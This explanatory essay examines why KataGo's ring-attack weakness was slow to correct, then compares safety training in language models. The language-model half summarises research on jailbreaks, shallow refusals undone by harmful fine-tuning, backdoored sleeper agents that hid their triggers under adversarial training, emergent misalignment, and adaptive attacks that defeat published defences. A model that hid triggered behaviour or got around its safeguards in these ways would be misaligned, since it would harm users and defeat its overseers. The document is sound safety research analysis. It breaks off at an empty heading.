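KataGo needed a million or more positions from ring games to learn to resist one attack that a person can grasp from a few examples. It had already trained for years, which may have made it harder to correct. Long training may leave a policy so certain of its usual choice that it hardly ever tries the right one. After long training, giving rare examples more weight may also stop helping, and the network may get worse at learning anything new. Developers may also have to go slowly, because new training can damage old skills. Researchers have studied all of these effects, but mostly in systems other than KataGo.

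### Learning from rewards and learning from answers

A policy that learns from rewards gets information about an action only by trying it. If the policy almost always picks a different action, it can take a very long time to change. When there are only two actions, we can calculate exactly how long.

Suppose the right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The network gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If *z* is the right action's score minus the wrong action's score, the probability of the right action is

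$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A standard method called policy gradient moves each score in the direction that raises the average reward. The average reward here is just *p*. Its slope is *p*(1 − *p*) for the right action's score and −*p*(1 − *p*) for the wrong one's, so the two scores move apart at twice that rate:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 2p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\frac{dz}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2$$

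Time *t* is the step size multiplied by the number of updates, so with a step size of 0.1, one unit of time is ten updates. Solving for the time it takes *p* to rise from *p*₀ to 50% gives

$$T_{\text{reward}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0}\right) + \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

Now suppose that somebody supplies the right answer, and training lowers the logarithmic loss −ln *p*. The slope is then 1 − *p* instead of *p*(1 − *p*), and the time is

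$$T_{\text{answer}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(2 - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right)$$

| Starting probability of the right action | Time to reach 50%, learning from rewards | Time to reach 50%, learning from answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 54 | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 4.0 |
| 0.01% | 5,009 | 5.1 |

The two times differ because of the extra factor of *p*. Making the right action ten times less likely at the start multiplies the first time by about ten but adds only about 1.2 units to the second. Most of the wait also comes at the beginning. About 2,500 of the 5,009 units in the last row pass while the probability rises from 0.01% to 0.02%, which would look like no progress.

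The calculation uses exact gradients. In practice, training estimates gradients from the actions the policy takes, so a policy with a 0.01% chance of taking the right action would usually go thousands of attempts without any direct evidence that the action is better.

A third action can slow the change further. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), by Mei and colleagues, compares two starting policies that both give the same action a 94% probability. The good start gives the best action 5% and the remaining action 1%, while the bad start swaps those two numbers. From the good start, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. From the bad start, it first moved towards an action that wasn't the best and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. The updates used exact gradients, so sampling noise didn't cause the delay.

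A policy that starts with no preference does much better. Mei and colleagues prove that if all *K* actions start out equally likely, the policy's shortfall in reward after *t* updates is at most 5*K*²/*t*. No comparable bound holds for every starting policy. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a review, explains that policy gradient always reaches the best policy eventually, but can take an enormous number of updates when the best action's probability is close to zero. Adding a regularisation term that penalises near-certainty gives a much better guarantee.

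### Entropy collapse

Training on rewards tends to push a policy towards near-certainty. Researchers track this with entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln \pi(a)$$

Here *π*(*a*) is the probability of action *a*. With two actions, the entropy is 0.69 nats when the actions are equally likely, 0.056 when their probabilities are 99% and 1%, and 0.001 when they are 99.99% and 0.01%.

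Training should lower a policy's entropy somewhat, because a good policy chooses good actions more often. Entropy that drops too early is a problem, which researchers call entropy collapse. Training reinforces the actions that have succeeded so far, so the policy samples the others less often, which leaves fewer chances to discover that one of them is better.

Most recent work on entropy collapse concerns language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a single training run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, by which time the agent had stopped exploring. In later versions of the agent, entropy also rose too high, which makes a model incoherent, so a correction for collapse has to avoid raising entropy too far.

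*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the drop in entropy mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, which led to a better result than expected. *UloRL* (2025) narrows this down to tokens in correct answers that the model already considered very likely. Leaving those tokens out of training raised entropy in all three models tested. This makes sense because raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9% improves the answers very little but cuts the combined probability of all other tokens from 1% to 0.1%.

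Heavy training beforehand can make the collapse worse. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) studies models that first learned from worked answers and then from rewards, using a common method called GRPO. For each problem, this method samples a group of answers and learns from the differences between their rewards. If each answer is right with probability *p* and there are *g* answers in a group, the average variance of the rewards within a group is

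$$p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

When every answer in a group fails, the rewards have zero variance and the model learns nothing from that problem. With groups of eight, this happens half the time if each answer has an 8.3% chance of success, and 92% of the time if the chance is 1%. Models that had trained longer on worked answers had more severe entropy collapse during the reward stage. Once the reward signal was gone, leftover effects of the training procedure could reduce the model's skill further.

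Given many attempts, the models in this experiment could still solve nearly as wide a range of problems as before, but each attempt was less likely to produce a correct solution.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) tested three remedies and found that all reduced entropy collapse to varying degrees. One was an entropy bonus that switches on and off to maintain a target level, but it needed careful tuning. A penalty for moving too far from a reference model also made training more stable. However, these methods track average entropy, which a rare case hardly affects. A policy could have acceptable average entropy and still give the right move a probability of only 0.01% in one unusual kind of position.

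### What KataGo learns from

KataGo's policy is trained to copy the results of KataGo's search instead of learning directly from rewards. If the search finds the right move, training resembles the case in the last column of the table above. A move that starts at 0.01% probability then needs about 5 units of time, compared with 5,000 when learning directly from rewards.

The advantage disappears if the search misses the move, because training the policy to copy the search keeps the move's probability near zero. Learning from rewards, though slow, would at least raise it a little. The policy's near-certainty therefore helps to explain why the error lasted through years of self-play.

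KataGo's value estimate learns from the results of games, and a confident mistake produces the strongest correction. In the nine-round experiment, every game that KataGo lost to a ring attack gave it a strong correction of this kind, but it still needed a great many. Weak corrections are therefore a poor explanation for its slow improvement after 2022.

The two-action calculation can't explain this, because in it each score can change independently. In a network, all the scores depend on shared parameters, and the other possible causes come from that sharing.

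### Extra weight on rare examples

One remedy for a rare error is importance weighting, which means counting each rare example several times. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights strongly affected a network early in training, but that the effect faded as training went on.

A simplified loss shows why. Suppose the network's margin on an example is *m*, meaning how far its output is on the right side of the decision, and the loss is e^(−*m*). An example with weight *w* then contributes

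$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

A weight of 10 is therefore equivalent to an extra margin of ln 10, or about 2.3. If the common examples have a margin of 5, the weighted ones need a margin of 7.3, or 46% more, to bring their loss to the same level. But a network that can fit all its examples keeps increasing its margins. When the common examples reach 50, the weighted ones need 52.3, which is less than 5% more, so the weights make almost no difference to the network's decision boundary.

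This argument depends on the network fitting every example, and KataGo can't do that, because many positions in Go could still be won by either side. KataGo also uses each position only a few times. According to Tseng and colleagues, its standard procedure takes about a million training steps for every 250,000 new positions, or about four steps per position. The effect of extra weight on ring positions should therefore fade much less in KataGo than in a classifier that goes over the same images hundreds of times, though nobody seems to have measured this.

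New experience also loses influence in another way when a program stores all its past experience. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a program adds one batch per round and samples evenly from everything stored, the newest batch supplies only 1/*k* of the training data after *k* rounds. (This Wu is not KataGo's developer.) After 1,000 rounds, the newest batch's share is 0.1%, and its influence on the network is correspondingly small. Learning on simulated robots and video games improved when programs sampled recent experience more often.

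KataGo avoids the worst of this by training on a sliding window of recent games. The window grows more slowly than the total number of positions, roughly as that total to the power 0.65. KataGo had about 3.1 billion positions when the ring training began in December 2022, and its default formula gives a window of about 70 million. It was adding about 53 million positions a month, so if the main run used the default, the whole window was replaced in about six weeks. The added ring games would have needed that long to reach their full share of the training data. This delay accounts for part of the couple of months before KataGo's results improved, and it is unrelated to how resistant the network was to change.

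### Retraining only the last layer

If a network already contains the information it needs, correcting it can be quick. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They took image classifiers that relied on misleading backgrounds, like the one that fails on a duck in a field, and retrained only the last layer, which combines the network's features into an answer. For this they used a small set of images in which the background was no longer a reliable clue. This worked as well as methods designed to prevent the problem during training.

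The classifiers had evidently learned to recognise the birds as well as the backgrounds, but gave the backgrounds too much weight in the final answer. Giving rare examples extra weight during ordinary training had failed to change networks like these, yet a small correction in the right place worked. A rare error may therefore be easier to fix when the network already has the useful features than when it has to build new ones.

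KataGo's network may or may not already contain what it needs to judge cyclic shapes. Tseng and colleagues write that the best Go programs fail to represent these shapes, but they infer this from how the programs play. To test it directly, researchers could freeze KataGo's network, train a small output layer to judge one kind of cyclic shape, and try it on the other kinds. If the layer judged those correctly too, the network would already contain what it needs; if not, training would have to change the earlier layers as well.

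No one appears to have published such a test. It would probably fail if David Wu is right that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once, because the correct count might then not be recoverable from any combination of the last layer's features.

### Loss of plasticity

A network's plasticity is its ability to learn something new. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026) say in *AltNet* that a network has lost plasticity when further training improves it less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialised network. The comparison matters because difficulty learning a task that is hard for both networks isn't evidence of lost plasticity.

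Maheshwari and colleagues summarise the early evidence. Ash and Adams (2020) gave a network a "warm start" by training it on half of a dataset, then continuing on the whole of it. The network ended up less accurate than one trained on the full dataset from the beginning. Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of tasks and found that the networks learned each new task less well than the one before.

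Reinforcement learning should make the problem worse, because a program that produces its own data faces a changing task even when the rules stay the same. Nikishin and colleagues (2022) found that such programs overfit to their earliest experience, a tendency they named primacy bias. They periodically reset the network's parameters and let it relearn from its stored experience, which often produced a better policy. Since the reset network learns from the same experience, the old parameters must have been part of the problem.

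A network that has been reset performs terribly until it relearns, which would be dangerous in a robot. Maheshwari and colleagues avoid this by keeping two networks. One acts while the other learns from their shared experience, and at fixed intervals they swap roles and the one that was acting is reset. On four simulated control tasks, this scored about 38% higher on average over the whole of training than the same learning method without resets. Halving the networks' size so that together they matched a single one gave nearly the same results, so the gain didn't come from the extra size.

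They also varied how many times the ordinary method updated its network after each action:

| Updates per action | Average score after 500,000 actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 190.7 |
| 4 | 254.6 |
| 8 | 294.3 |
| 32 | 161.9 |

More training on the same experience helped at first but later did harm. The two-network version scored 385.7 with only 4 updates per action.

It is still unclear why networks lose plasticity. Some units stop responding to any input, parameters grow, and internal features become less varied, but researchers have found counterexamples showing that none of these is a general cause.

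Growth in the parameters is at least easy to understand. In a network with normalisation layers, multiplying all the parameters by the same number barely changes the output, so the effect of an update depends on its size relative to the parameters. For plain gradient descent, the effective learning rate is

$$\tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|^2}$$

where *η* is the nominal learning rate and ‖*θ*‖ is the overall size of the parameters. If the parameters double in size, each update has a quarter of its former effect.

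*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) connects this to a network that memorises its training examples long before it finds the rule behind them. The paper's networks learned to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 117, training on a fifth of the possible pairs. Most had memorised those pairs within about a thousand steps, but learning to answer the others correctly could take far longer, because the network first had to replace its early features. Lyle and colleagues found that temporarily raising the effective learning rate sped this up, and also helped with warm starts and reinforcement learning. The increase has to be temporary because large updates prevent the fine adjustments that good performance needs.

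*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) links plasticity to the shrinking spread of a policy. The robots it studies choose continuous actions, such as how far to turn a joint, from a bell curve of width *σ*. As *σ* shrinks, the gradients grow at least in proportion to 1/*σ* and the sharpness of the loss in proportion to 1/*σ*². Halving the width therefore makes the loss about four times as sharp, and the largest safe update is about a quarter as big. In the two-action example, by contrast, near-certainty makes the gradients vanish. KataGo is closer to that case, because Go moves are separate choices.

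Failures that look like lost plasticity can also have other causes. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with noisy sensors and measured plasticity as the share of a new error that the network could remove in a fixed number of steps. Plasticity loss was greatest early in training. Resets helped on the two harder tasks but not on the easiest. In the hardest noisy settings, the program failed mainly because its estimates of future reward became unstable. Programs like these learn partly from their own predictions, while KataGo's main value estimate learns from who won, so this problem should affect KataGo less.

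### Gradual change

Many experiments on plasticity use sudden, extreme changes. In one common test, a network learns to match images to random labels, and then all the labels change at once. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) examines how much of the loss of plasticity comes from the suddenness of the change.

They first repeated the standard test with handwritten digits and a small network. The network learned the first set of labels perfectly, but after 50 sets it could only guess. They then made the change gradual, blending the old labels into complete uncertainty and then into the new ones. With the smallest steps, each covering 2% of the change, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. With steps of 50%, the network did better than with a sudden change, but its accuracy still declined.

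The type of task also matters a great deal. When Liu and Mou kept the labels but shuffled the pixels, a similar network lost only about 10 percentage points of accuracy over 100 tasks. They suggest that the network could reuse much of what it had learned.

Their explanation is that a sudden change can leave the parameters stuck in a poor region of the new loss, while a small change moves the best parameters only slightly, so training can still reach them. They prove this for a simplified case where the network starts each small change close to a well-behaved minimum. Real networks may not meet that condition, and in one test, networks trained with their gradual version still lost a little plasticity after 35 tasks.

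KataGo's training looks more like the gradual version. Its games change slowly as it improves, and only 0.08% of its games produced the first ring positions. The rules of Go stayed the same, so most of what the network knew remained useful. Liu and Mou's results therefore suggest that KataGo's loss of plasticity should be mild, though their networks were much smaller and none was trained by self-play.

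### New training damages old skills

Developers could speed up a correction by training almost entirely on the rare case, but they usually don't, because the network would get worse at everything else. This is called forgetting. For example, retraining KataGo for small boards made it forget important corner sequences on the full board.

A single parameter *x* is enough to show how the share of corrective examples matters. Suppose the loss in common positions is ½*x*², which is lowest at 0, and the loss in ring positions is ½(*x* − 1)², which is lowest at 1. If ring positions make up a share *s* of the training data, the average loss is

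$$(1-s)\,\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + s\,\tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2$$

This is lowest at *x* = *s*. If the share is 0.1%, training moves the parameter only a thousandth of the way towards the value required for the rings, and further training won't move it any closer. If the share is 10%, training moves it a tenth of the way, and the loss in common positions rises from 0 to 0.005.

A large network has many parameters, so it may be able to handle both common and rare positions well. If it can, the share of rare positions in training affects how long the correction takes but not the final result. KataGo seems closer to this case, at least for the original attack, because it learned to beat that attack even though ring games were well under 1% of its training.

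The two KataGo experiments support this. The share of corrective games was at least 30 times larger in the nine-round experiment than in the main training run, but in both cases KataGo needed on the order of a million positions from those games to resist the original attack. The comparison is rough because the experiments measured success differently and used different learning rates, but it suggests that the small share of corrective games in the main run explains why the correction took months, not why it took so many examples.

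Forgetting isn't inevitable either. In the nine-round experiment, unlike the defending networks, the adversaries did not keep training on their old games. Tseng and colleagues note that each round of attack training was long enough to push all the previous round's games out of the training window. The adversaries could still beat the earlier KataGo networks after learning new attacks. This doesn't prove that they remembered the old attacks, because the new ones probably worked against the older networks too.

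### Would a fresh network do better?

The vision transformer is the clearest evidence that KataGo's long training history is not the main obstacle. It started from random parameters and trained for only 650 million steps, compared with 11.8 billion for the KataGo network of June 2022, but it also misjudged rings.

Results from KataGo's own newer networks are harder to interpret. The December 2023 and May 2024 networks use a design that first appeared in January 2023. According to KataGo's *Releases*, this design trains faster and learns more effectively than the older ones. When it joined the main run in March 2023, its learning rate was still far higher than that of any other network, according to KataGo's training site. A high learning rate is one remedy for lost plasticity, yet new adversaries later beat both networks.

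Neither page describes how these networks were initialised. Tseng and colleagues' diagram shows the December 2023 network as trained from the May 2023 one, but their layers have different shapes, so the parameters can't simply have been copied across. The diagram may only mean that the December network learned from self-play games played by older networks, as new networks in the main run do. If the December network did start from random parameters, it acquired the same weakness from that data.

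The site also doesn't explain how training began for KataGo's later, larger networks, including one that outside contributors trained, which joined the run in April 2026. No one has published an adversary trained against these networks.

Other evidence against a general loss of plasticity comes from KataGo, which learned to resist the second ring attack faster than the first. A network that was losing its ability to learn should have been slower the second time. This evidence is suggestive at most, because better training positions may have hidden a decline.

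The fresh networks acquired the error without a long training history. Testing whether a long history makes the error harder to remove would take two networks of the same design. One would start from KataGo's parameters from before December 2022. The other would start from random parameters and train on ordinary games, stopping as soon as it reached superhuman strength. Both would then train on the same mixture of ordinary and ring games, and researchers would count how many ring positions each needed before it could beat attacks it had not seen. No one has published this comparison for KataGo or any other Go program.

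## Do language models show the same pattern?

Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a collection of text that often contains trillions of tokens. In a much shorter second stage, developers fine-tune it to behave as a helpful assistant and to refuse harmful requests. Safety training is the part of this stage that deals with harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets around the refusals.

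If language models are like KataGo, they should fail on inputs that safety training seldom covers, and further training should remove those failures slowly. The evidence for the first prediction is fairly strong. The second prediction is true of some failures and clearly false of others.

### Refusals and the first few words

A model can pass a safety test after learning little more than how to begin a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained Meta model with 7 billion parameters (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, 2024). The model gave no harmful answers, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

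The same model without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The model had already learned in pretraining that help rarely follows a refusal. Safety training could therefore succeed by changing only the first few words of an answer, a shortcut like bird classifiers' reliance on backgrounds.

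Current models seem to take this shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared models' predictions before and after safety training, token by token, on a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed far more in the first few tokens than in later ones.

Harmful answers that are already under way are therefore rare in training. People who write training examples don't normally write half a harmful answer followed by a refusal. When a model learns from ratings of its own answers, it nearly always opens with a refusal to harmful requests, so training hardly ever reaches the later part of a harmful answer, much as a policy with collapsed entropy stops sampling alternatives. When answers got past the opening without a refusal, the rate of harmful content rose from near zero to over 50%.

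Developers can train for this case once they know about it. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which an answer starts unsafely and then turns into a refusal, which often made the model more resistant to common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gets a similar effect by introducing training examples in stages. Over the first 128 tokens of unsafe answers, its method suppressed the unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as standard training. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

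The model may also have much of the information it needs. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal activity separates harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal is strong at the special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, and much weaker at the words of the answer. Similarly, the bird classifiers had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

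### Behaviour tied to a rare trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately created an extreme version of a rare case by training language models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared in the input, and then to do something harmful. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, training on human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

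It isn't surprising that the bad behaviour survived ordinary fine-tuning, because a trigger that never appears in the safety examples doesn't affect the average loss. Its survival through adversarial training is more worrying, because that training was meant to find it. But Hubinger's team deliberately trained the model to behave this way, so the experiment is evidence about how hard the behaviour is to remove, not about how often normal training produces it.

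Later work has found trigger-tied behaviour that nobody wrote into the training examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which the team calls emergent misalignment. They also produced models that showed this broad misbehaviour only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word.

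A question's format can trigger misaligned answers even if no one intended it to. Models gave misaligned answers more often when Betley and colleagues asked for answers in the format of the training data, such as Python code. Some of these models had shown no sign of misalignment on the ordinary questions, so a developer who tested them only on those questions would have missed the problem.

### Pretraining and the thin layer of correction

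Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that later training easily undoes safety training because safety training uses much less data than pretraining. Their measure is the compression rate, which is the length of a text after compression with the model's predictions, divided by its original length. This amounts to the model's average logarithmic loss on a dataset, in bits.

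Suppose someone has a large pretraining dataset and a small safety dataset, then adds a little new data of some other kind. Ji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the model's fit to each of the older datasets gets worse in inverse proportion to its size:

$$\frac{\text{loss of fit to the safety data}}{\text{loss of fit to the pretraining data}} \sim \frac{\text{size of the pretraining data}}{\text{size of the safety data}}$$

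If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times larger than the safety dataset, training on new data that raises the model's loss on pretraining text by 0.001 bits per token raises its loss on safety text by about 1 bit per token, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues call this effect elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

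The theorem assumes that the data follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution. It also treats the model as if it had trained on all the datasets together, whereas developers train models on one dataset after another. The case for elasticity therefore depends mostly on the experiments.

In the first experiment, the team fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved a snapshot after each third of the training. They then trained earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones, and later snapshots on the answers of earlier ones. Training later snapshots on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different text, so the loss may have been lower because the earlier snapshots' answers were easier to predict.

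Ji and colleagues' second experiment is more convincing. They trained two models, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B, on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but they got worse faster and ended up less safe than those that had seen fewer. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were close to their pretrained behaviour. Models trained to write positive film reviews, then negative ones, showed the same pattern.

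The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and TinyLlama snapshots taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. These are all small models by current standards, and the researchers say that cost kept them from testing the effect across the whole of pretraining and alignment.

Fine-tuning can quickly undo safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. Fine-tuning changed the first few tokens of the answers the most, and a training method that limited changes to those tokens made the refusals last longer.

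Language models and KataGo both received a small amount of corrective training after much more earlier training. KataGo's earlier training was years of self-play, and its developers have kept ring positions in the training mix since the correction began. But somebody who fine-tunes a released language model can leave out the safety examples. The KataGo results therefore show how slowly a correction spreads to new cases, whereas Ji, Qi and their colleagues mostly show that a correction can disappear quickly when later training doesn't maintain it.

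### Blocking an attack after one example

Some corrections to language models are very fast. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that a developer had seen one successful example of each of six known kinds of jailbreak. They had a language model write about 1,000 variations on each example, then used these and harmless requests to fine-tune a separate classifier that screens requests before the main model answers them.

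New jailbreaks of the same six kinds then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Modified versions, which differed from the observed examples in ways the team had chosen beforehand, succeeded less than 1/15 as often. The number of harmless requests the classifier blocked rose only slightly. These figures are averages over three protected models, including GPT-4o.

People had to find only one example of each kind, but the classifier needed more than one to learn from. When the team trained it on the original examples without the variations, jailbreaks succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when it had all the variations. Even so, a thousand variations is far fewer than the million or more positions KataGo needed to resist one ring attack.

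The test was also easier than the ones KataGo faced, because nobody retrained the attacks against the new classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to design attacks that get past it. The method also requires the developer to notice the first successful jailbreak before it does much damage, so it is a poor safeguard where a single harmful answer could be disastrous.

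### Emergent misalignment and its repair

Betley and colleagues' experiment also shows that a heavily trained policy can change quickly, and in situations far from the new training data. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to their selected questions. After training on the 6,000 coding tasks, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the newer GPT-4.1 about 50%, while weaker models hardly changed.

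Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the apparent intention behind the assistant's answers. A malicious assistant would write code that secretly endangers a user who asked for help.

Misalignment can be even quicker to remove than to cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. After 200 harmless examples, the model no longer showed misalignment in their tests. Harmless examples unrelated to safety could also work.

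To explain this, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined the model's internal features and found one that responds to text in the voice of toxic characters. It became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The same kind of misalignment also appeared when the team trained models with rewards for bad advice. A reward is a single number that carries little information about how a malicious assistant talks, so the model probably already had a representation of one.

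Later studies support this explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features in previously well-behaved models. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining dataset for text that activates these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

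Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model that had only been pretrained. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't seem to be just the return to pretrained behaviour that elasticity might suggest. Pretraining seems to teach a model to imitate many characters, and a little fine-tuning seems to be enough to switch between them.

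### Which corrections are quick?

The answer depends partly on whether the model can already produce the desired behavior. After pretraining, a language model can already refuse requests and act as a well-behaved assistant, so fine-tuning only has to make these behaviors more likely. KataGo's network, by contrast, seems to have had to learn how to judge rings.

How easily training removes a failure also depends on whether the corrective examples activate it. Emergent misalignment and the sleeper agents' behaviour both came from fine-tuning, so pretraining had reinforced neither. Yet 200 harmless examples eliminated emergent misalignment in Wang and colleagues' tests, while the sleeper agents' behaviour persisted through much more training. Emergent misalignment affects answers to ordinary questions, so harmless examples probably activate the responsible feature and weaken it. A response to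 a rare trigger stays inactive during such training, so the examples don't change it.

This is also a reason to be careful with the result of 200 examples. Wang and colleagues measured misalignment on 44 questions, and good answers to those don't rule out bad answers to questions in a format closer to the insecure code. Another reason for caution is an experiment cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Researchers penalised the misaligned features during training, but by the second pass through the data the misalignment had returned in a form that avoided the penalty. Removing the relevant directions from the model's internal activity altogether worked better, and the misalignment did not return on the second pass.

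Finally, failures are much easier to correct when the list of them is fixed. Peng and colleagues had six kinds of jailbreak to block, but real attackers can change their methods once they see the defence.

### Published defences against adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others prompt injection, in which third-party text, such as a web page the model reads, makes the model do something the user didn't ask for. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

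| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Further training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks that the attacker is assumed not to know about | 2 | 76% to 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

The defences in the second row most closely resemble KataGo's extra training. One of them, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed collection but 96% of the adapted ones. KataGo showed the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks.

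Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power, and in the tests of filters they also let the attacking program see the filter's confidence scores. They wanted to find out whether each defence could fail, not how many resources an attack would need. They used different tests for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. Human attackers had less information, but in a competition with more than 500 participants they collectively succeeded in every scenario. On the subset where the team compared human and automated attacks, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time.

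Nasr and colleagues note that adversarial training has made image classifiers robust when each round of training included newly optimised attacks. The classifiers were robust only to the kinds of attack used in training, and roughly the same thing happened in KataGo's nine rounds.

### Model size and adversarial training

Larger language models are not reliably harder to attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested models ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. Tseng and Gleave, from the KataGo research, were also on the team. When the task was judging film reviews, an attack worked almost every time on the smallest model but less than 20% of the time on one with 12 billion parameters. On the spam task, though, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse under attack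 than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training quickly made the models more robust. In each round, the team attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, then trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, the attack's success rate dropped from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, or about 1,000 attacked examples. More rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation.

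The training protected the models better against some new attacks than others. The team had trained them on attacks that add text to the end of an input. When the added text came slightly earlier, the large models kept most of their protection and the small ones kept less. When it came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. This failure is the clearest parallel with KataGo, where the defence against one form of ring did not protect the network from the next. The larger models' better protection against the smaller change gives some reason for optimism.

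Attackers currently have the advantage in computation. For a model of any given size, if the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before to keep a success rate of 2%. Larger models reduced this advantage, and if that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more computation than defending. Howe and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extrapolation, and most of their evidence comes from classifiers, which perform a much simpler task than chatbots.

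### More time to think

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so developers can give it more computation on a hard question, much as KataGo can search longer before a move. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra computation protected OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini from attacks, without any adversarial training for the tasks. It made both models more resistant to many kinds of attack. The attacks' success rate often fell towards zero, but in some important cases the extra computation didn't help.

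*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the results are uneven because extra thinking time helps more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. In its experiments, extra thinking time helped most for models that were already fairly robust, for example because of adversarial training. If this is right, extra thinking time will be least useful on the unfamiliar inputs where it is most needed. KataGo's search had a similar limit with rings.

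### Separate classifiers

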